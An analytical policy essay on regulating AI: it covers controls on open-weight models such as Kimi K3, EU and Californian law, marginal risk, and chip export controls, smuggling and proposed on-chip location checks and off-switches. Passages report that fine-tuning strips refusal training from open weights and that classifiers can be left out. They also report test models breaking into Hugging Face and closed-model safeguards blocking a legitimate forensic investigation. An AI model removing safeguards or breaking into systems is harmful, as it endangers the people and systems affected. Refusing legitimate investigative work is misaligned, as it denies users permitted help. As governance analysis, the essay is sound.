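When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could switch the model off, train a new safeguard and deploy it for every user, because the model ran only on servers Anthropic controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this for the copies other people hold.

Built-in safeguards do not last either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that anyone who has the weights can get past them by fine-tuning the model. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, with relatively little data, and a little more training can undo this. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites research from May that found this quick and easy. Closed models have classifiers as a second layer of protection, but someone who downloads a model can leave these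 out.

A developer that finds a flaw in its model can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. European law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but a developer may never learn what people do with the copies they keep, and it can't report incidents it doesn't know about.

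Many customers want to run models on their own machines. If a hospital does this, the supplier can't withdraw the model, change it overnight or read the patient records that go through it.

### The attempt to control encryption

The US government has tried before to control software that anyone could copy. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which could legally go abroad, and foreign readers could scan the pages into a computer.

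US export controls on encryption mostly affected the companies that obeyed them. American firms sold foreign customers deliberately weakened versions of their products, and in 1995 a French student took eight days to break the encryption in one of them. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption program, sued the government, and a federal court ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the controls and let people publish encryption code freely.

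In *Banning What Beats Us*, polispandit calls this the closest legal precedent for controlling published weights, but it is a shaky one. An appeals panel agreed with the lower court in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The judges had also relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas. People don't read K3's 2.8 trillion weights that way, and American courts have not settled whether weights are speech.

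Encryption software is a good comparison for published model weights in some respects. Copying it costs almost nothing, one publication is enough to spread it everywhere, and a control binds domestic companies while foreigners get the same thing elsewhere.

The main difference is hardware. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer. If each of K3's weights takes four bits, the model fills

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes.

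An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 18 of them just to hold K3. Most people who use K3 must therefore go through a host, which a government can find. A model with 8 billion weights takes only 4 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on a laptop, so small models are much closer to PGP. The comparison with PGP will become more accurate as developers fit more capability into small models.

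Encryption was also easier to recreate than a large AI model. A competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description of the mathematics, so restricting one program, such as PGP, did little to stop strong encryption from spreading. Very few organisations could train another K3, so preventing the release of a model that size would keep such models scarce for a while.

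### Who can still receive an order

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right choke points. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. As with export controls, the answers depend on whom the ban applies to, because publishing a model, storing it for download, running it and selling a product built on it are separate acts, often by separate companies.

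Testing before release gives a regulator the last chance to change every copy of a model with one order, by telling the developer to fix it or hold it back. Testers of an open-weight model should assume that somebody will remove its safeguards. For example, before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, and tested those versions.

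American policy places fewer demands on open models than on closed ones. The White House's voluntary testing framework covers closed models and is not to be interpreted as restricting open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objects that developers of open models should also have to reduce foreseeable risks, but calls banning the models a terrible idea.

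An American testing rule would not apply to Moonshot anyway, but the company did offer K3 through its own service on 16 July, before publishing the weights on 27 July. In between, the British and American testing institutes examined K3's hacking skills, and they reported on 23 July. Neither institute could have ordered Moonshot to delay publishing the weights if it had found something alarming.

A government with authority over the developer can also set conditions on publication, such as requiring it to keep its largest model closed, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or give defenders a few months' head start. It could also require licence terms, which remain attached to copies after publication. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot's reasons were evidently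 commercial, but a regulator could ask for similar clauses on safety. A big host would probably obey them because it has assets and can be sued, but a criminal would not.

The developer also controls its future models, so an order to the developer can change the supply of new models even though published ones stay in circulation. Sharma argues that countries that adopt Chinese models depend on future releases because old weights soon become outdated.

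Export licensing works poorly once a model's weights are published. If developers had to check every recipient's identity, they could no longer offer the weights to everyone, and an article in Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the core of open access. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule put export controls on some closed weights but exempted published ones, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* attributes the exemption to the fact that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication, and adds that officials don't currently enforce the rule. Moreover, export law governs what leaves the United States, and K3 comes from abroad.

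Officials could also ask Hugging Face, an American model-sharing company, to remove K3 or check who downloads it. That would stop casual users and the many programs that fetch models automatically, but determined users could go to Alibaba's Chinese site, ModelScope, or get the files from someone who already has them. Uko reports in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible, and Sharma doubts that a true download ban would be lawful. A takedown would also deprive regulators of information, because much of what is known about the spread of open models comes from Hugging Face's download counts and its labels for derivative models.

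Cloud hosts matter more for a model as large as K3. A government can order a host to stop serving it, keep records of its use or block certain requests. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which argues for abandoning export controls, says the firms that provide access to models are often better placed to act. A well-enforced rule on hosts would take K3 away from most American businesses within days. Companies with their own chips could keep using it, as could customers of foreign hosts.

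Such a rule would also need to define "Chinese model". Cursor's Composer 2 is an American product that began as Moonshot's K2.5. A rule that covered it would restrict American software companies, but exempting derivatives would let a host train K3 a little further and serve the result under another name.

Procurement rules are the easiest to adopt, because a government needs little new authority to decide what it buys and runs. Sharma writes that every restriction Congress has enacted works this way. The annual defence bill of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days. But a ban on purchases can miss free software, because a contractor can download a model such as Alibaba's Qwen without buying anything from Alibaba. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that the 188 Chinese firms barred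 from defence contracts include Alibaba, which has threatened to challenge the ban in court.

Rules on government use may also affect private firms. When Washington banned DeepSeek from government use in October, The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that the ban might influence which models software companies and cloud providers chose. A supplier that sells the same product to agencies and private customers has good reason to build only one version, without DeepSeek. Firms with no government customers can ignore the ban.

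The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans can send to listed foreign organisations, but it does not forbid Americans to download what those organisations give away, such as model weights. Listed organisations need a licence to receive American goods and technology. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), this requirement covers everything subject to the export rules for the newest entries, and officials will refuse licences by default.

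Putting a developer on the Entity List may do little to limit the use of its published weights. Zhipu, the company behind the Z.ai brand, has been listed since January 2025. It still released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Hugging Face used the model in July to investigate a break-in. A listing could still deter large firms, especially hosts that must negotiate with Moonshot before they can serve K3, and it makes American chips harder for the developer to obtain.

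Courts can still hold companies liable for harm caused by the models they deploy. If a bank's K3-based assistant gives away customers' details, a court can order the bank to pay, wherever the weights came from. A bank that expects this will test the model first or demand evidence from its supplier that it is safe, and developers who want banks as customers may then improve their models. The Atlantic Council favours this general approach under the motto "regulate conduct, not code". Liability has the least effect on people who intend harm, because they hide, and on small firms with too little money to be worth suing.

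### The dispute over Kimi K3

The Trump administration considered most of these measures long before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 officials discussed putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, issuing a security warning about them and using powers over domestic supply chains. A fourth proposal was an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Since nobody can guarantee the security of any large model, that order would have worked much like a ban. Colleagues who feared that the measures would stifle innovation stopped all four.

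K3 revived the ideas. It was the largest open-weight model yet published, and according to Uren it ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index and second on another. It was also much cheaper than its closed competitors, though its developer, Moonshot, said it still trailed the best of them. By then some of the officials who had opposed restrictions had left the White House.

Within a week, officials were accusing Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said it had covertly distilled American models on a large scale, and the administration named Anthropic's Fable as one of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". The White House also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3, according to Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. Nvidia's chief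 executive disputed this. Moonshot has not disclosed what it trained K3 on, according to Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*.

Distillation probably explains only part of K3's performance. Dean Ball, who had by then joined OpenAI, and the researcher Nathan Lambert both thought its importance was overstated, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's. The accusation of distillation was still politically useful. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that officials could treat covert, large-scale distillation as theft and ordinary distillation as normal practice, which let them threaten Chinese companies while still supporting open models in general.

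Industry answered with an open letter on 24 July. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, among them Google, Amazon and OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find flaws in weights they can inspect, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They want targeted legal remedies for unlawful distillation. Many of the signatories also have a financial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that open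 models run on, and hosts such as Fireworks sell access to the models.

David Sacks, still an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. An Axios source said such laboratories or their allies brought officials a new idea for a ban every few months. In public, however, OpenAI signed the letter, and Anthropic, which did not, also opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

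Much of the outside commentary opposed a ban too. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices, and warns of retaliation. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* is more sympathetic to restrictions and points to K3's lack of guardrails. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every model, American or Chinese, should have to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control to gain market access. This is fairer than banning one country's models and would give developers a reason to make their models safer. But an open-weight model that failed would lose only its hosts and business customers, and anyone could still download it.

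*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Anthropic, acting on its own, had meanwhile changed its service so that customers could no longer edit a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. In late November the Commerce Department left Moonshot off the list but added seven firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that it suspected might divert chips.

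Congress had so far only made recommendations. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models, comparing them to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and good enough. According to the report, Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the economy, much of this use is hard to track, and the United States has no competitive open alternative at the same price. The report's first recommendations are to build such an alternative and to find out which models are running where.

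The Huawei case shows the risk of acting late. Sharma notes that Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, that approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and that the work remains unfinished six years later. She argues that the comparison fails for model weights, because nobody can embargo or remove a file as they would a radio. It fits better for the things around them, such as the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that make it expensive to switch to another country's models.

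The measure that most visibly hurt Moonshot was Commerce's November restriction on remote access to advanced chips, which did not concern the company's weights. Days later, The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot had abandoned a plan to use a data centre in Indonesia. The restriction may slow the development of a later Kimi model, but it does not affect K3.

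### How Beijing handles its own open models

The US government has authority over those who host or use Moonshot's models in the United States, but not over Moonshot itself. Moonshot is a Chinese company, so the Chinese government can regulate it, but that authority doesn't extend to people who use its models abroad.

So far the Chinese government has encouraged its companies to publish model weights. Sharma describes open weights as the free part of a larger offer to developing countries. In that offer, Chinese firms earn money from cloud services and chips, and the government promises training and help with AI. Companies also have their own reasons to publish. Uren quotes a product director at Z.ai saying it is "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models".

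China encourages AI companies but keeps control over them. Since August 2023 it has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to register their models and, in many cases, pass a security assessment. These rules cover public services but not research, so they do not require a licence to publish weights. But a company whose main market is China can hardly ignore the officials who approve its services. The state also supplies capital and controls exports of sensitive technologies.

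Uren and Sharma both mention reports that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of China's most advanced models. Uren expects the government to become uncomfortable as open models get better at hacking, since people inside China can misuse them too. Most of the strong open-weight models are Chinese, so these controls would restrict open AI far more than anything the United States has considered. Copies of K3 would remain, but the weights of its successor might not be published.

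American threats could make such a decision less likely. *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese officials and state media present the scrutiny of K3 as an attempt to contain China. A government that has said this may not want to appear to be giving in.

### Open models in European and Californian law

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions under a free licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for firms that build on the model. The developer must still meet the Act's requirements on training data and copyright.

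The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines also require a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, without payment or separate terms for large users. The clause on big hosting companies would therefore probably disqualify K3, however much compute Moonshot used.

The developer of an open model with systemic risk is subject to the full set of European duties, but can't fully carry out some of them once the weights are published. If the Commission asked for a recall, the developer could only delete its own download page and write to the hosts it knows. The duties to test and assess the model are more useful because the developer can complete them before publication.

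Some developers may prefer to stay out of Europe. Meta's licence for some Llama models excludes companies based in the EU. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company still builds the model into a product for the European market, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The Commission can then hold the company responsible, though it may be a small firm that knows little about how the model was made.

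An early version of California's SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, required developers to be able to shut down a powerful model completely. Supporters of open models objected that no one could do this for copies on other people's computers, so the bill would in effect forbid publishing model weights. The legislature then narrowed the requirement to copies under the developer's control. The amended bill would also have made anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model covered by the bill responsible for the new version, in place of the original developer.

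SB 53 avoids a conflict with open development because it has no shutdown duty and developers can make the disclosures it requires whether or not they publish the weights. The emergency shutdowns that Californian and federal legislators proposed in 2026 would revive the old objection that shutdown rules conflict with open development.

### How much danger one more open model adds

Whether any of these controls is worth its drawbacks depends on marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do without it. In July 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA applied this test to open weights, found too little evidence to justify restricting them, and recommended that the government keep monitoring them instead.

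People who apply the test can disagree because they choose different baselines. The joint British and American evaluation found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other frontier models, so K3 seems to add little compared with them. But closed models come with classifiers and a company that can suspend accounts. For an attacker, the better baseline may be the strongest model available without these safeguards, which was an earlier open model.

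That baseline is also flawed because it rises with every release. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and each new open model lets an unskilled attacker complete four more steps than the last. Each release adds little, but after eight the attacker can complete the whole attack. A regulator who compared each model only with its predecessor would never see an increase large enough to justify objecting. The findings also go out of date quickly, since K3's successor matched Mythos 5 within months.

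Open models also help defenders. In July, after OpenAI's test models had broken into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models. Their safeguards blocked the work, because the evidence contained real attack commands and the providers couldn't tell an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A ban on Chinese open models would have denied it that tool. This is one case, and a special-access programme for investigators might have let Hugging Face use a closed model instead, but it had no such access at the time.

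A 2026 paper also called *The Open-Weight Paradox* goes further and argues that restrictions can make matters worse by moving risk to less supervised places. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 100 people try to misuse a model through American hosts, which catch 40 of them, so 60 succeed. If the government then bans the model, some of the 100 give up and the rest move to places where nobody is watching. Misuse rises from 60 cases to 70 if 70 people move, but falls to 30 if only 30 do. The ban increases misuse when more people move than the hosts had failed to catch.

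The argument is strong for a small model that runs on a laptop, because almost everyone could move. It is weaker for K3, because each person who moves needs about 18 expensive chips or a foreign host willing to serve them. The paradox also holds only if the hosts were supervising their customers before the ban. If American hosts caught nobody, a ban could not increase misuse by driving people elsewhere, though it would still take the model away from everyone who used it well.

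Shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would send the rest of the world to Chinese models, according to an article in Just Security. Universities and governments that can't afford to train their own models would still need some to build on. American regulators would have even less influence over Chinese models, since they can set conditions for an American developer before it publishes.

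## Control over advanced chips

American officials can make it harder for Moonshot to get the chips to train its next model, even though they couldn't stop it publishing K3. Chips are the least decentralised part of AI development. Even if many new developers entered the field, nearly all of them would buy or rent hardware from the same three designers, who would order most of it from the same Taiwanese manufacturer.

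### Why chips are easier to control than models

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute a good target for regulators. It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in 2023 were above 100 megawatts, the size class used to train GPT-4. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two developers can't use the same computing power at once, whereas any number of people can use copies of a published model. It is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up their speeds. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated.

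Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties. They rated trained models high only on concentration, because few organisations could build a frontier model in early 2024. That rating would be lower today, while the concentration rating for chips would be much the same.

The concentration starts with ASML's lithography machines. The most advanced ones print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and they took decades and billions of dollars to develop. As of 2023, according to Ansari, TSMC's only rivals in making leading-edge chips were Samsung and Intel, and the world had fewer than two dozen plants for chips below 14 nanometres. (The number names a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller means more advanced.)

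An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from this memory. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each fills 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so for a single user it can produce at most

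3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens a second.

The later H200 does arithmetic no faster, but it reads 4,800 gigabytes a second and can reach 69. Chip designers such as Nvidia combine these parts and sell the finished chips, so export controls on those chips mostly apply to the designers.

### How an export control works

When a cloud company in Malaysia with a Chinese parent orders Nvidia chips from Taiwan, the US Commerce Department claims authority over the chips even if they never enter the United States. It does so under a rule that covers foreign goods made with American technology.

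Nvidia first has to classify the chip. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H200 this is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

A chip that scores 4,800 or more falls into the strictest category, called 3A090.a.

Nvidia then has to look at the buyer. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that a sale needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is located elsewhere. This has been the rule since November 2023, and Commerce repeated it in May 2026. For the Malaysian company, officials start from a presumption of denial, so an application would almost certainly fail. Anyone who ships the chips without a licence risks fines, imprisonment or the loss of all export privileges, which could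 ruin a company that sells mostly abroad.

### Four changes of direction in two years

US policy on who may buy these chips has been unstable. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped sales to most countries. GAO, the congressional watchdog, reported that companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

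In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the formal policy in January in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X (TPP about 20,900) fall within these limits, but Nvidia's B200 (about 36,000) does not.

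Sellers of advanced AI chips to China must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and buyers must check who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the tests must take place in the United States, so chips from Taiwan must enter the country first, and the government raised its tariff on chips with the same performance limits at the same time.

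Sales of a chip model to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for American use, it could sell 500,000 to China, with about as much computing power in total as Huawei would ship in a year at its late-2025 pace. The limit rises with American demand, which is odd if the aim is to keep China's total below a safe level.

Case-by-case review gives officials a lot of discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. In March 2026 the press described a quite different plan, which would have based licensing worldwide on how many chips a company wanted. The lowest tier covered orders of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors,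 according to researchers at Fudan University. The government withdrew the plan before issuing it.

The latest change came on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted remote access, formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule, and required licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on. American companies operating there are exempt if the seller files reports. The cancellation removed most of the Diffusion Rule's provisions, including its controls on closed model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). None of the main changes the bureau lists concerns the H200 policy.

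Within two years, the United States planned to ration chips to most of the world, dropped that plan without replacing it, allowed China to buy a chip it had previously withheld, and then tightened controls on countries near China. A company planning a data centre that will take three years to build can't predict which rules will apply when it opens.

### What control over chips can steer

The number of chips a training run needs shows which developers these rules can affect. If C is the run's total FLOP, r the useful operations per second from each chip and t the running time in seconds,

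number of chips = C ÷ (r × t).

An H100 that achieves 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds.

| Job | FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on a billion tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | Less than one |
| Training Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 |
| Training GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,800 |
| Training Grok 4 (speculative estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 161,000 |

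A government that controls chip sales has a good chance of preventing a foreign company from assembling 161,000 H100s. It would struggle to prevent one from getting 1,900, and it has no chance of preventing the fine-tuning job, which takes the equivalent of about six days on one chip. In practice, a developer would spread that job over several chips to fit the model in memory. Developers also need compute for experiments, so a laboratory needs more than the table shows.

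Serving a popular model also takes many chips. Fireworks handles 40 trillion tokens a day. Handling that many with a model of K2's size would take roughly 75,000 H100s, assuming two operations per active weight for each token and the same efficiency, although saving and reusing earlier calculations would lower that figure. Chip controls can therefore limit how many customers a foreign company serves with a model it has already trained.

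Chip controls give regulators little influence over what anyone builds. An order for 10,000 chips looks the same whether the buyer plans to build a model that reads X-rays or one that writes malware. Officials can attach conditions to a licence, as they did for the H200, but they have little ability to check compliance after delivery.

Only a few governments can use this power, because the most important suppliers are in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Ansari cites research that uses the term "Compute South" for countries with little influence of this kind and "Compute Desert" for those with almost none. Since November, the American government has been able to refuse chips to Brazilian developers, while Brazil has no equivalent way to steer American developers.

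Governments that control other choke points can retaliate. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* says China's licensing of rare earths and critical minerals has turned export controls into a contest in which both sides have leverage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining several layers of control, such as compute thresholds, limits on running models and checks on cloud customers, because evading all of them is harder than evading one. It warns that if each country acts alone, developers will exploit the gaps between jurisdictions.

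### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

They have almost certainly limited how much hardware Chinese developers own. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, accounted for only about 3% of the AI computing power shipped worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. Chinese training runs have also been small. The largest runs have been growing about five-fold a year, so the estimated 86-fold gap between Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 puts K2.5

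log 86 ÷ log 5 ≈ 2.8 years

behind in compute. Yet K2.5 came out only six months after Grok 4 and did about as well on Epoch AI's index, so the gap in capability was far smaller than the gap in hardware.

Critics see this as evidence that the controls backfired. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the restrictions may well have stimulated Chinese developers instead of holding them back, and Asia Society says they accelerated domestic investment and workarounds. Developers who can't buy more chips do have a strong reason to use their existing ones efficiently.

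But developers everywhere want to save compute, and even an efficient company would be stronger with more chips. Moonshot's plan to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia, which it dropped after the November rule, suggests it wanted more chips than it could get at home.

Some of the best-known Chinese successes are also weak evidence about the current controls. The first controls, from October 2022, covered chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's processing speed but had slower links. It could legally sell the H800 in China until the US government tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were trained on H800s.

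The controls probably delayed Chinese developers at the frontier by some months, and perhaps set back their ability to serve customers by more, since better training methods help less there. Any precise number of months would be a guess, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had long denied such smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang maintained Nvidia itself had complied with the export controls.

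Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia that Commerce has since put on the Entity List. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips in its data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia has not found proof of smuggling, and the Justice Department is still investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

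The case shows how much enforcement depends on the seller, which earns money from each sale and may lose track of the chips once a customer has them. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked in his opening statement whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

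AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have been diverted. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them. That is around 7% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, or two years of Huawei's output at its late-2025 pace. Other estimates are much lower. Ansari quotes an earlier judgement that most assessments found diversion "relatively small and insignificant".

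Prosecutors have uncovered only a fraction of what SemiAnalysis estimates. One of the larger cases, which became public on the day Trump announced the H200 decision, involved H100s and H200s worth $160 million, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or half a percent of a million. Such a leak is trivial compared with the world's supply, but it is enough for nearly three simultaneous training runs the size of K2.5's, and so enough to build a very capable model.

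China is also trying to make its own chips. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which had no extreme-ultraviolet machines. ICLE, an American think tank, calls this a significant achievement for a company under such restrictions, though TSMC had reached 3 nanometres. The experts Ansari cites disagree about China's progress since then. One describes Chinese manufacturing as generations behind in key areas, while another finds that domestic chips are close to matching recent Western designs. Huawei's small share of shipments suggests that volume is still a problem, whatever the quality of its best chips.

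American officials take competition from Chinese chips seriously enough to discourage other countries from buying them. In May 2025, they warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

A government can also make its controls too strict. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls lead the rival to develop its own chips faster, while loose ones allow persistent evasion. If so, selling China some H200s might delay Huawei by taking its customers, but it would also give Chinese developers more compute immediately. The H200 rule makes sense only if the delay to Huawei outweighs the extra compute.

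### Tracking chips after they are sold

Several proposals would let governments follow or limit chips after delivery. Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 rates how close each one is to working.

| Mechanism | How it works | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-data analysis | Officials search customs records for suspicious routes | Deployable now |
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit data centres and examine the chips | Deployable now |
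| Chip registry | Each chip has an identity, and owners report transfers | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | Secure circuits count the chip's operations | Needs research and development |
| Off-switch | The chip stops unless someone renews its licence | Needs research and development |
| Joint control of training | Several parties must approve a run before it starts | Speculative |

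Location checks are the most promising remedy for smuggling. A server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, at 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

300 × t ÷ 2 kilometres away.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in any city in mainland China. The test can prove that a chip is near Singapore because a smuggler can't speed up the reply. But smugglers can delay it, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is in China, and no reply may only mean that someone has switched the chip off. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that might support it. The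 Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location verification for exported chips.

Metering and off-switches are much further from being ready. One design places 10,000 security blocks on a chip, each of which disables part of the chip when its licence runs out. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. But Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If companies began now, this would happen in 2032 at the earliest, and the chips already in China would still lack the mechanisms.

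An off-switch must also withstand tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari expects existing protections to stop most companies that merely want to avoid paperwork. A state with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protection on individual chips, but doing this for thousands would be impractical, so he recommends designs that leave evidence of tampering that inspectors can find. States pose a greater danger during manufacture, when one could insert a weakness that affects every chip.

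An off-switch that lets a government disable smuggled chips could also let a hacker disable chips in a hospital. Importing countries also object that it would give a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, power over their infrastructure. This suspicion already affects trade. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. If American chips come with an off-switch and Huawei's don't, some buyers will prefer Huawei. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip might reassure importing countries, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

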